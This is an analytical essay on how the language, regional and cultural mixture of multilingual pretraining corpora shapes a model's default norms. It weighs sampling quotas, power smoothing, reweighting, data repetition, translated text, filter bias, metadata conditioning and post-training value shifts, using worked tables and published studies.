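Each line of a frame for pretraining would describe one stratum by language, region, register and period. Region matters because countries that share a language can have different emergency numbers. Register matters because a statute gives the legal drinking age, while a forum thread may reveal when people actually start drinking. Period matters because norms change. A corpus of 1950s newspapers would teach a model what their readers took for granted about husbands and wives. Each line would also give the quota, the unit of counting, the evidence behind the quota and the amount that developers managed to collect.

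One line of a sampling frame might set a quota of 2% of tokens for online discussion in Spanish from Mexico between 2015 and 2025, based on Mexico's population, and record that the developers obtained 0.6%. A Mexican linguist could object to the percentage, the use of population as its basis, the choice of online discussion over radio, or the shortfall. Nobody proposes the mixture that results from a crawler and a set of filters, so it is much harder to dispute.

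Outsiders can reconstruct some of these choices afterwards, but it takes a lot of work. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports an audit of six finished corpora, including 1.28 billion tokens of unpublished novels and 600 billion tokens of filtered web pages, to measure how much American English goes into models' training data. Ziems and colleagues observe that most people who use language models have little influence over how developers design them. A published frame would give users specific choices to dispute, even though they still wouldn't have a vote.

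Documenting a sampling choice doesn't make it a good one. The British National Corpus had documented quotas, but a committee still chose them. Setting a target for every combination of criteria would also be impractical, because thirty languages with four regions each, six registers and three periods make 2,160 strata. The corpus's designers found this impractical too and set separate targets for each criterion, as developers would probably have to do.

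Developers building pretraining data to a sampling frame would at least have some of the labels they need. Most pipelines already record language, and classifiers can supply register. *Register Always Matters* (2025) analyzes pretraining data by register. Region is harder to determine from a web page.

### Dividing a token budget

The easiest way to divide the training budget among the strata is to copy the proportions of the available text, but the places with the most people often don't have the most text. In *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, Dunn and Adams (2020) took 16.65 billion words from Common Crawl pages of 2014 to 2017 and assigned them to countries by web address, such as .ca for Canada. South Asia had 23.3% of the world's people but 2.7% of the words, while Eastern Europe had 2.4% of the people and 27.4% of the words.

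Some of these gaps arise because Dunn and Adams had to leave out .com and other addresses that name no country, which left North America with only 1.4% of their words. But the mismatch is general, since word counts correlated with population across countries at only 0.39, or 0.49 when they adjusted population for internet access. A second collection, of tweets sorted by place, also had a correlation of 0.39 with unadjusted population. Its correlation with the web text was just 0.05, so two large convenience samples gave almost unrelated pictures of which countries write the most.

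Developers could instead give every language an equal share, or a share proportional to its speakers. A common compromise is power smoothing, which raises the size of each language's text to a power α before comparing sizes. A language with *n* tokens then gets

share = *n*^α / (sum of *n*^α over all the languages)

With α = 1, each language's share matches its share of the available text, and with α = 0, all languages get equal shares. Values in between raise the shares of small languages part of the way toward equality.

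Suppose a developer can train on 500 billion tokens, and has 800 billion available in language A, 40 billion in B and 1 billion in C. Raising each size in billions to the power α = 0.3 gives 7.43, 3.02 and 1, which sum to 11.45. C's share is 1 / 11.45, or 8.7%, which is about 44 billion tokens. Only 1 billion are available, so the model has to train on each of them about 44 times. The table compares this with the other rules, assuming for the speaker rule that A has 400 million speakers and B and C have 200 million each.

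| Rule | A | B | C | Times the model reads C's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to text (α = 1) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 0.6 |
| Power smoothing, α = 0.7 | 88.3% | 10.8% | 0.8% | 4 |
| Power smoothing, α = 0.3 | 64.9% | 26.4% | 8.7% | 44 |
| Proportional to speakers | 50% | 25% | 25% | 125 |
| Equal shares (α = 0) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 167 |

In the rows below the first, C gains weight only because its text is repeated. Repetition has diminishing returns and can do harm, and it adds no text from new people. If C's billion tokens come mostly from Bible translations, training on them 44 times will teach a model no more about what C's speakers think of divorce than training on them once.

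Only the speaker-based rule refers to a population of people. Power smoothing uses only the amount of text, so C would get 8.7% whether it had 200 million speakers or 200,000. A developer can raise α to limit repetition, but at 0.7 a language with a quarter of the speakers falls back below 1%. Power smoothing repairs a convenience sample, but a supporter of sampling frames can't use it to justify a quota. Speaker counts have problems too, since many people use several languages and someone must decide where to count them.

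*AFROSCOPE* (Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed, 2026) applied power smoothing with α = 0.3 to sentences in 640 African languages, first to each language's share and then to the shares of domains such as news and government text within each language. The data was for training programs that recognise languages rather than for pretraining, but it had much the same imbalance. The ten largest languages fell to 9% of the sentences, from 29% in the largest source collection. Text from the Bible fell to 53.5%, from 73.1% in that collection and 94.7% in another. The Bible's share is still high because smoothing can't add everyday text that nobody has collected.

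### Reweighting regions within a language

The same arithmetic applies within one language. To match the Spanish text to the populations of the six countries, a developer would weight each country's tokens by the country's share of people divided by its share of tokens. The next table shows these weights for a total of 86.8 billion tokens, using round populations of 48 million for Spain, 46 million for Argentina, 130 million for Mexico, 20 million for Chile, 52 million for Colombia and 34 million for Peru.

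| Country | Tokens available | Share of tokens | Share of people | Times the model reads the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 48.8 billion | 56% | 15% | 0.3 |
| Argentina | 12.8 billion | 15% | 14% | 0.9 |
| Mexico | 10.8 billion | 12% | 39% | 3.2 |
| Chile | 6.6 billion | 8% | 6% | 0.8 |
| Colombia | 4.9 billion | 6% | 16% | 2.8 |
| Peru | 2.9 billion | 3% | 10% | 3.1 |

With these weights, the model would train on the Mexican text about three times and on only a quarter of the text from Spain. A developer who didn't want to repeat any text would have to stop at 27.5 billion tokens, when the Mexican text ran out.

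Uneven weights also cost precision. Meng gives the penalty in terms of CV, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. When the sample is a small part of the population, the penalty comes to

effective sample size ≈ *n* / (1 + CV²)

CV² is about 1.22 for the weights in the table, so the 86.8 billion weighted tokens give an average about as precise as 39 billion evenly weighted ones would, a loss of 55%. Giving the six countries equal shares would leave the equivalent of about 40 billion. Matching Dunn and Adams's web text to the populations of all sixteen of their world regions would leave the equivalent of about 29% of the original. These calculations treat each token as a separate survey answer, but thousands of tokens may come from one writer, so the proportions are more informative than the totals.

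For a default norm, the loss from reweighting is small compared with the gain. Random error in billions of tokens is negligible even after the penalty, whereas Spain's share was wrong by about 42 points before the reweighting. But for grammar or general knowledge, the developer discards most of the text from Spain and gains little.

Weights can't correct selection within a country either. Tripling the weight of Mexican web pages triples the influence of Mexicans who write for the web without adding anything from those who don't. Meng adds that weights are usually estimated themselves, and that errors in them can keep the overall error far above that of a random sample.

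### BigScience and the ROOTS corpus

BigScience was a one-year research collaboration that began in May 2021 and had more than a thousand participants. Its members wanted to train a large multilingual model on better-documented and more representative text than earlier developers had used. They produced ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus, and used it to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters.

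*Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2022) describes the planning. The organisers named twelve groups of human languages in advance, including Arabic, Basque, the Indic languages and the Niger-Congo languages of Africa. They defined representativeness by geography and social context, so that each language would include text from the relevant dialects and regions. They then held online events where volunteers entered possible sources into a catalogue, with details such as language, place, owner and licence.

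The organisers thus had a rough target population and a partial list, but no quotas, and the list was unbalanced. Only 41 people contributed at the events. In the first 192 entries, English and Spanish accounted for about half of the records for the target languages, and Chinese appeared less often than French or Vietnamese. Modern Standard Arabic had 13 entries and Classical Arabic five, while no other variety had more than two. McMillan-Major and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to which sources exist and partly to the volunteers' countries and languages. The form also let contributors give a location as broad as a continent or as narrow as a region within a country, so the organisers couldn't report systematically on geography, which they had set out to balance.

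*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants then suggested 456 more websites to widen the geographical range. Sources the community chose and documented eventually supplied 62% of the corpus. The team took the other 38% from a web crawl because it wanted a model comparable with earlier ones, which had relied heavily on crawled text, and because it lacked about a third of the data it needed to make the best use of its computing budget. Native speakers set the filters for each of the thirteen languages in the crawled part.

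English makes up 30% of ROOTS, Simplified Chinese 16%, French 13% and Spanish 11%. The languages that Laurençon and colleagues class as African, which exclude Arabic, account for 0.4 of its 1,600 gigabytes. A quota of even 1% would have required 16 gigabytes, forty times as much. The organisers would have had to find more text, repeat what they had or report a shortfall. Without a quota, they could include the Niger-Congo languages as planned and still give a model almost no text to learn them from. ROOTS is good evidence that a community can choose most of a large corpus source by source, but its developers never tested whether they could meet a set of target shares.

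### Open corpora of 2025 and 2026

More recent projects have fixed different things in advance. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a set of open multilingual models whose developers reduced the dominant strata by sampling English and computer code at half their natural rate. This is a mild correction, since English that made up half of a collection would still make up a third afterwards if nothing else changed. The developers also paid attention to variation within a language, drawing Catalan text from the Central, Valencian and Balearic dialects.

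Latam-GPT was built for a region, Latin America. Its developers took Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on 300 billion tokens of Spanish, Portuguese and English. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) reports that a significant portion of this text came directly from countries in the region. Grieve and colleagues also allow for rebalancing by further pretraining, so developers don't have to train a new model from scratch, though the model then starts with the norms it learned from the first mixture. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) uses a curriculum, a plan for the order in which a model sees its training text, to try to represent languages equitably.

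Other collections select documents by copyright status. *The German Commons* (2025) presents 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German from institutional sources, in seven domains including law, news and science, with a licence tag on every document. *Common Corpus* (2025) includes public-domain books and newspapers in many languages. Its largest newspaper collections are American, with 199.3 billion tokens, and French, with 110.8 billion. Spanish newspapers have 8 billion tokens, and Portuguese books and newspapers together have 2.6 billion. New Zealand's newspapers have 12.6 billion, nearly five times the Portuguese total.

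Those amounts depend on what libraries have scanned and when copyright expires, not on how many people speak each language. Because many works enter the public domain only decades after publication, selecting texts by licence also tilts a corpus toward the norms of earlier generations. A sampling frame that included time period would show that tilt before training began.

*GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026) does set explicit percentages, though for a collection of sentences with translations for Ghanaian languages, meant for translation rather than pretraining. Its builders divided the collection into 55% conversational, 30% educational and 15% cultural or literary material. They picked sentences for their relevance to the intended uses, so the selection within each part rests on judgement, as it did for half the books in the British National Corpus. They report that in pilot training, perplexity,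 a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 22% lower than with unfiltered data, and translation scores were 15% better. Because that comparison tests the filtering and everything else they did together, it doesn't show how much the percentages contributed.

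## The case for web-scale collection without cultural quotas

The British National Corpus (BNC) stopped at 100 million words, which in 1990 was as much text as its sponsors dared hope for. Kilgarriff and colleagues argued in 2007 that the web had changed this. They estimated that Google gave everyone access to about 8 trillion words, eighty thousand times as much, and that researchers could build a corpus of the BNC's size in a few weeks. Online newspapers and blogs cost almost nothing to collect. A team that can collect every sermon on the web can postpone or avoid deciding how much of its corpus should be sermons, which a committee that can pay for only 100 million words has to decide at the start.

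Kilgarriff and colleagues still wanted a reference corpus to be balanced, and they pointed out that the million-word Brown corpus had been useful for some kinds of research for forty years. They thought the right contents and size for a corpus depend on how people will use it. But they had linguists and dictionary makers in mind, who can ignore the parts they don't need, whereas a language model learns from all of its training data.

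Opponents of quotas for pretraining data argue that a model's abilities come from the volume and quality of its training text, and that much of what it learns in one language transfers to others. In their view, a quota makes developers discard good text from large strata and repeat poor text from small ones.

### One pipeline for more than a thousand languages

The FineWeb2 dataset shows how far collection without quotas can reach. Penedo and colleagues could not tune filters by hand for every language, so they experimented on nine, including Arabic, Swahili and Telugu, and looked for rules that would also work for the rest. One rule sets a filter's threshold for Telugu so that it removes the same fraction of Telugu Wikipedia as the filter removes of English text. They compared such rules by training 207 small models on 29 billion tokens each.

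FineWeb2 tested 197 benchmarks for evaluating its models and kept the 84 on which scores rose steadily during training, varied little by chance, soon exceeded guessing and ranked the models consistently. Models trained on FineWeb2 beat models trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages, though datasets that specialists had built for a single language sometimes did better. Planning quotas for all 1,868 pairs of language and script in FineWeb2 would probably be impractical for a committee. But only 203 of the pairs have at least 10,000 documents, and about a third have no more than 100.

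The pipeline therefore optimises the test scores of small models. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that many non-English benchmarks are machine translations, and they did not consider how well a test fits the local culture when they chose theirs. A filter chosen this way could remove most pages about Kenyan inheritance customs without lowering any score.

Volume alone isn't enough even for ordinary tests. *EstLLM* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model did better after further training on the Estonian National Corpus than on FineWeb2's much larger Estonian section, in which the developers found many poor machine-translated websites. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that in German, 3.6 passes over 28 billion tokens of carefully filtered text beat a single pass over 100 billion tokens of more varied text. Both results favour quality over quantity, but they are weak evidence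 about quotas because no one in these experiments chose text by who wrote it.

### What languages share and what they compete for

In 2020, researchers found that models of fixed size eventually got worse at each language as developers added more, and they named this the "curse of multilinguality". *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) measured the effect in 774 training experiments. It estimates that serving four times as many languages, without getting worse at any of them, takes 2.74 times as many training tokens and a model 1.4 times as large, or about 3.8 times the computation. Each language then gets 32% less text, and what the model learns from the other languages makes up the difference. The penalty for adding languages also shrank as models grew.

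Longpre and colleagues tested which languages help each other by training models on two languages in equal parts and counting how many tokens each model needed to match one trained on just one of the two. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, ahead of French with 16 and Spanish with 13. But on average, pairing languages slowed learning slightly when they shared a script and more when they didn't. Low-resource languages such as Urdu and Pashto had negative scores, meaning slower learning, with every other language in the comparison.

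Sharing helps much more when one language has very little text. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) limited the Arabic training text to 200 million tokens, repeated up to 100 times, with or without fresh English text mixed in. They measured loss, or how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In their largest model, with 1.43 billion parameters, adding English cut the Arabic loss by 12.9%, compared with 3.1% from careful tuning of the training settings. Adding English improved loss as much as having two to three times the Arabic text would, and improved accuracy on a set of school science questions as much as having two to thirteen times the Arabic text.

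The science questions were translated from English. Facts about magnets on an English page are equally true in Cairo, so a model benefits from using them to answer questions in Arabic. But the same page doesn't explain what Egyptians expect of a wedding guest, and the transfer that helps with magnets may also help explain why Mor-Lan and colleagues got American answers in other languages. Evidence that languages share knowledge is therefore a good reason to include plenty of English in an Arabic model's training data, but a poor reason to let that English text determine the model's defaults.

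Developers also worry about how well models will perform in English when its share of the data falls. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, varied that share from 0% to 100% in models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. When they held the total at 100 billion tokens, loss in the other 29 languages stayed about level until English reached 40%, then began to rise, although test scores held up. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, even a 60% share of English did not harm the other languages. Performance in English improved with the number of English tokens. They conclude that each language needs enough text, and that developers should spend their effort on collecting and cleaning text in small languages "rather than on costly data balancing operations".

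Foroutan and colleagues also found lower English test scores when the other languages were balanced, but this is weak evidence against balancing. In one set of runs, English always had 40% of the tokens, and the other languages shared the rest either in proportion to their available text or by power smoothing with α of about 0.3, as in the worked example of the previous section. English test scores averaged about 50% with proportional shares and 43% with smoothing. They think English does better with proportional shares because German, French and other related languages then get more text. But with 25 languages, the English loss was practically the same under both rules, at 2.678 and 2.675. A drop of seven points in test scores is hard to explain when the models predict English equally well.

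An Indian project found a much smaller loss when it continued training a model on 120 billion tokens, 55% English and 45% Indian languages (*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, 2026). On MILU, a test that covers Indian languages and English, accuracy in Kannada rose from 32.8% to 47.2%, while accuracy in English fell from 65.6% to 63.9%. Accuracy in Hindi, initially the strongest Indian language, fell slightly. A second mixture with an even larger share of Indian languages brought no overall improvement.

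Advocates of quality can add that cleaning text in one language sometimes helps the others too. *ÜberWeb* (2026), which describes a 20-trillion-token corpus, attributes many cases of interference between languages to poor data rather than limited model capacity. Better selection of English text raised scores in 12 of 13 other languages, by 3.9% on average. Better selection of text in the other languages raised English scores by 1.2%. Together, these experiments suggest that a developer can move a large share of the budget away from English with a modest loss in performance, as long as good text is available in the languages that gain.

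### How often a model can reuse a small stratum

There often isn't enough text to fill a cultural quota without repetition. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, summarise the result that shaped practice on repetition for several years. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text for up to four passes was nearly as good as training on new text, that further passes brought meaningful gains until about the sixteenth, and that the gains ended at about the fortieth.

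Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this more directly by comparing each model trained on repeated text with a matching model trained on fresh text. Tokens in a second pass were worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh ones. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes, or after about ten in very long training runs. For a fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell as models grew, from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion.

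Those figures apply when the whole corpus repeats. In a multilingual mixture, only the small strata repeat, and the fresh text around them slows memorisation. Sedova and colleagues carried out more than 2,000 training runs, many of which mixed a limited amount of German, French or Swahili with unlimited English. Models predicted the scarce language best after as many as 15 to 20 passes over its text. In a related experiment with Wikipedia and scientific papers, models predicted the smallest collections best after about 30 passes. Further passes made predictions worse.

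For repeated text, they use a formula adapted from the 2023 work. If a stratum has *U* tokens and the model reads them *r* times, then

worth in fresh tokens = *U* × [1 + *k* × (1 − e^(−(*r* − 1) / *k*))]

The constant *k* sets how quickly repetition loses value, and researchers estimate it from training runs. Early passes count almost in full, but the text can never be worth more than *U* × (1 + *k*), however many times it is repeated. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which language C has 1 billion tokens and the developer can train on 500 billion. It uses *k* = 15, a value chosen only for illustration.

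| Rule | Passes over C | Tokens spent on C | Worth in fresh tokens | Tokens left for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to text | 0.6 | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 476 billion |
| Equal shares, at most six passes | 6 | 6 billion | 5.3 billion | 254 billion |
| Power smoothing, α = 0.3 | 44 | 44 billion | 15.1 billion | 325 billion |
| Proportional to speakers | 125 | 125 billion | 16.0 billion | 250 billion |
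| Equal shares | 167 | 167 billion | 16.0 billion | 167 billion |

Going from 44 passes to 167 takes 123 billion more training tokens and gains the equivalent of less than one billion. The extra tokens mainly displace fresh text in language A. Even this estimate overstates the value of repetition, because the formula lets that value level off but never fall. In the experiments of Chai and Xiong, about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended up worse than a single pass over the same text. Nearly all of those runs combined many passes with a model that was large for its text. A model trained on C's text 167 times would very probably be worse at C than one trained on it 20 times.

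The evidence on 44 passes is less clear. If 15 to 20 passes were best, C would get 3% to 4% of the budget instead of 8.7%. But Jeha and colleagues' largest model did best when Arabic made up a tenth of a 97.3-billion-token run, enough for about 49 passes over the 200 million Arabic tokens, though the best version of the model may have come before the end of the run. C has five times as much text as the Arabic collection. Sedova and colleagues found that the best number of passes is lower for larger collections and larger models and higher for longer training, and that choosing it only roughly does little harm. For a large model, 44 is probably too many, but perhaps not disastrously so.

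Developers often limit how many times they repeat a language's data. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) describes a recipe that aims for equal amounts of data in all languages but allows no more than six passes over any language's data. Swedish and Persian got one pass, Estonian 4.5 and the smallest languages six. In the example, this rule gives C 1.2% of the tokens.

Repetition is a strong objection to equal shares for languages with little text, but a much weaker one to rebalancing countries within a large language. Matching the Spanish text of six countries to their populations required 3.2 passes over the Mexican text. By the same formula, these are about as useful as 3.05 passes of fresh text, a loss of 5%. Most of the text from Spain would go unused, but the text that replaces it is nearly as useful for learning Spanish, so repetition hardly counts against regional quotas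 in Spanish.

All these experiments measured prediction or test scores, so they show when repeated text stops teaching a model the language. That text may stop teaching the model the speakers' norms much sooner.

### Translated and synthetic text

Developers can generate more text for a small stratum instead of repeating what they have. *Marco-MoE* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes open models for 29 languages, trained on text that includes large amounts of machine translation. A language model translated English questions and answers, along with scientific and mathematical material. In a trial where translated questions and answers made up half the text, average reading comprehension scores rose from 82.2% to 83.5%. Small languages gained more, with Kazakh rising from 72.9% to 77.1%. Translations supplied about 52% of all tokens in the last of the four training stages.

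Translating foreign web pages into Kazakh gives a model more practice in the language, but the pages keep the conventions of the country where they were written. Suppose an American page includes the advice to call 911 if a child swallows bleach. The Kazakh translation contains useful vocabulary and sound first aid, but the phone number is still American. Such pages also make American conventions more common in Kazakh text, so a model is more likely to assume them when someone asks a question in Kazakh. A developer could fill a Kazakh-language quota entirely with these translations and move the model's default norms further from Kazakhstan's. To prevent this, a sampling frame would have to specify where a text originated as well as its language.

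The evidence for this argument is indirect. Jiang and colleagues tested the translated material on reading comprehension, general knowledge and mathematics. For cultural knowledge, which they considered scattered and scarce, they looked for web pages whose language matched their apparent country of origin. They would not have needed this extra step if translation supplied the same cultural knowledge.

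Synthetic text, which a model writes from scratch or by reworking existing pages, has a different weakness. Jiang and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to break broad cultural themes into detailed topics, then generated multiple-choice questions on them. This can make rare knowledge more frequent in the training data, but only if the generating model already has it. A village custom that nobody has described online won't appear, or will appear as a guess. For languages without a well-filtered web collection, they also had a model rewrite pages as summaries, lists or encyclopedia-style prose. Such rewriting may keep the facts on a page, but it will probably lose the tone of an argument between neighbours, from which a reader could infer what each took for granted.

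### Whose writing passes the filter

The main objection to collecting at scale is that developers still choose between groups of writers when they decide which pages count as good text.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* They took the kind of filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which favours web pages that resemble a set of trusted sources, and ran it on articles from high school newspapers across the United States. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and urban areas were more likely to pass. All the articles were student journalism, so the filter was not simply separating news from advertisements or spam. Its scores also did not agree well with other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary prizes.

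In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range of people. They collected 10.3 million web pages on which people or organisations describe themselves, and extracted their interests, social roles and locations. They then applied ten filters that developers had used to select high-quality or English text. Some of the quality filters selected sites largely by topic. Some of the language filters missed English from certain parts of the world, so a website from one of those regions could be removed before anyone had judged its quality.

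These studies examined older filters for English, and a newer filter may favour different people. But developers still rely on filtering, and some filter very selectively. Jiang and colleagues kept only the 10% of pages in their own English crawl that a classifier ranked highest for educational value. The classifier would presumably rank a textbook-like account of marriage law above a forum thread of complaints about in-laws, although the thread may reveal more about what people actually expect of a marriage.

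Supporters of web-scale collection can reply that developers need to repair biased filters but can do so without setting quotas. Penedo and colleagues used word lists to clean up data in small languages, but the lists proved too strict for some, such as English-based pidgins, which share much of their vocabulary with English. To fix this, they also kept documents whose web addresses contained the language's name or a related country ending.

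Developers may even benefit from loosening their filters. When Sedova and colleagues trained small models on 30 billion tokens, repeating the top 1% of pages by quality score gave a loss of 2.80, while using pages between the 90th and 99th percentiles gave a better loss of 2.33. They did not check whether the wider selection included more kinds of writers, which would depend on why the filter had ranked those pages lower.

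To find this kind of bias, an auditor has to sort pages into strata and compare the fraction kept in each, but doesn't have to set quotas. Suppose a region supplies 10% of the pages in a crawl, and a filter keeps 5% of that region's pages and 10% of all others. The region's share of the filtered pages falls to 5.3%. Repairing the filter so that it keeps the same fraction everywhere restores the region's share to 10%, even if 30% of the language's speakers live there.

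## The case for labelling sources or setting norms after pretraining

Quotas can change which country's norm a model applies by default, but any single default suits only some of the people who ask. Sampling Spanish text from the six countries in proportion to their populations would cut the probability that the model gives Spain's emergency number from about 0.56 to about 0.15. That would help someone in Puebla but hurt someone in Seville. No set of proportions can give both people the right number for their own country.

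Labelling sources and setting norms after pretraining both leave the mixture as it is and try to give each of them a different answer.

### Training with the source in view

Metadata conditioning means adding a document's source or region to its text during training. A news article from Colombo might begin with its web address, then "Sri Lanka" and "Asia", then the headline and the story. The model still learns to predict each next token, but its predictions for the story are now conditioned on the label. If the article mentions the census office without naming the country, the label links that office to Sri Lanka. In the sum from the first section, a label in the prompt largely determines P(*s* | *q*), the estimate of which society the question is about, and the model then has to supply that society's norm.

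*MAPLE* tested source labelling on English-language news from 18 countries. Its developers trained pairs of models from scratch, with 0.5, 1 or 3 billion parameters, on the same 41.9 billion tokens and with the same settings. In each pair, one model's training data included the web address, country and continent before every article, while the other's included only the articles.

The main test has 1,700 questions that leave out the country, such as which department publishes census figures. Each question has different correct answers in two countries, and both are among the four options. GPT-5.4 drafted the questions, an automatic check matched the answers to online sources, and a majority of three human reviewers accepted 46 of 50 sampled questions. The developers asked a model each question twice, first with a label for one country and then with a label for the other. To pass, the model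 had to score the labelled country's answer above the other country's both times.

| Model size | Passed with labels in the test only | Passed with labels in training and test | Gain from labelled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% | 1.74 points |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% | 2.77 points |

Without labels in the test, every model scores zero, because the two versions of a question are then identical.

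Labelled training helped, but most of the effect came from the prompt, and even the best model failed on three quarters of the pairs. The larger model trained on bare articles switched its answer in 21.36% of pairs when the prompt supplied a country. Besides the labels, the prompts specified in plain English which country the question was about. The difference between the two model sizes is much larger than the gain from labelled training at either size, but size may not explain all of it because the developers worded the prompts differently for each.

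Some ordinary models did as well with labels only in the prompt. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model switched in about 25% of pairs, and a Llama model of similar size in about 16%. A newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters switched in less than 4%. These models learned from different data, so they are poor controls, but they show that a model can reach this level of switching without *MAPLE*'s training method.

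*MAPLE* also reports larger gains on outside benchmarks. At 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on international opinion surveys, and by 13.5 points on BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge in different cultures. It rose by 5.1 points on NormAd, which asks whether someone's behaviour in a short story would be acceptable in a given country. But these figures compare a model given labels in both training and testing with one given them in neither. On the switching test, the same comparison would have attributed about 24 points to labelled training instead of 2.77. Isolating the effect of labelled training on the outside benchmarks would require testing the model trained on bare articles with labels in the prompt, and the paper reports no such result. Other models had mixed results when labels were added only to the prompt. Qwen2.5, for example, gained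 9.6 points on NormAd but nothing on BLEnD.

The evidence on values has the same problem. The developers placed the models' answers on a map of countries drawn from the World Values Survey, which interviews people around the world about religion, family, work and politics. Using labels in both training and testing cut the average distance between the 3-billion-parameter model's answers and the requested country from 5.79 units to 2.61. But the requested country was among the three closest in only 3 of 15 cases, the same number expected from guessing at random among those 15 countries. The answers may have moved toward the middle of the map more than toward any particular country.

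### Addresses, missing regions and missing labels

The web address alone improved prediction of news text nearly as much as the full label did. Country or continent names alone helped less, and adding them to the address made little difference. About 43% of the addresses contain a country code, usually in an ending such as .lk for Sri Lanka. An address also identifies the publication, so it can distinguish a business daily from a tabloid in the same city. Metadata conditioning therefore takes little extra work, because crawlers already record the address of every page and developers only have to stop discarding it.

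Labels don't make up for missing text. Models trained without data from one continent were worse at predicting news from that continent, whether or not their training data was labelled. A label on Peruvian pages can stop a model from confusing them with pages from Spain, but it doesn't add to the content of those pages.

A model that relies on labels also needs them to be correct. As the developers replaced more of the test labels with wrong ones, the labelled models became less accurate, while the accuracy of the others barely changed. A service that guessed a user's country from their phone's connection would give a traveller confident answers for the wrong country.

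People often ask questions without saying where they are, so the model will often have no label to use. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues studied this case with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025). They built 32 grammars from five two-way choices and trained models on strings of symbols from all of them. For some models, they labelled half of the strings with these choices. They then gave each model the start of an unlabelled string and checked whether it could finish the string grammatically.

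Given the first five symbols, the model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, and the model trained with all five labels never did. Given 25 symbols, both succeeded a little over 80% of the time, and a model trained with three of the five labels reached 88%. Higuchi and colleagues conclude that labelled training makes a model worse at working out the grammar from a short prompt, but can help once the prompt contains enough information.

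A short prompt such as "What is the emergency number?" gives a model few clues about which country is meant. If real languages behave like these artificial ones, metadata conditioning could improve a model's answers for a named country while making its defaults less reliable. Nobody has tested this on norms, but one of *MAPLE*'s checks is consistent with it. The check compared two 1-billion-parameter models with a different architecture, one trained with labels and one without. On unseen news, the labelled model had a perplexity of 9.33 when given labels, better than the unlabelled model's 9.97, but 10.45 when the labels were missing. Training on some unlabelled text may not be enough to prevent this, since half of the strings in the artificial experiment had no labels.

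A provider could avoid the problem by inserting the user's country into every conversation. The model could then give the right emergency number, but the country's name would help much less with questions on which residents disagree.

### What fine-tuning changes

People who favour setting norms after pretraining can cite experiments in which the same pretrained model expressed different values depending on its post-training. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Preference optimisation usually follows, training the model on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better.

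Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both stages. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. When they fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, its answers on immigration became 38 points more likely to be neutral. Nearly all of that shift happened in the first 9% of the training steps. When they fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses, its answers became 1 point more likely to be neutral and 15 points more likely to be supportive. Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so the difference came from the fine-tuning data.

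Preference optimisation on a standard dataset usually changed these stances less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the better and worse responses in each pair tended to express nearly the same values. However, one method made answers on climate change 27 points more supportive. When the researchers built pairs whose responses differed in values, preference optimisation could reshape the model's stances too.

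This is good evidence that a small amount of later training can override the stance a model would otherwise take on a familiar controversy, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar norms. Pretraining data includes many arguments for and against immigration, so fine-tuning only has to select among them, but the data may include almost nothing about how a family in rural Kenya divides an inheritance.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the mix of opinions in training data. They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers, and built eleven training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. On the questions covered in training, the models gave the dominant group's answer even more often than it appeared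 in the data. The effect remained when the researchers compared full probabilities, so it doesn't come only from always choosing the most likely answer. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

They also tried to undo a political lean by fine-tuning eleven versions of a Llama model, which ranged from almost never to almost always agreeing with Democrats, and then training each one again. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every version back to an even split when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers without a separate scoring model, left the versions close to where they started when the new data was balanced. Some training sequences that used reinforcement learning could not restore an even split with any mixture of answers.

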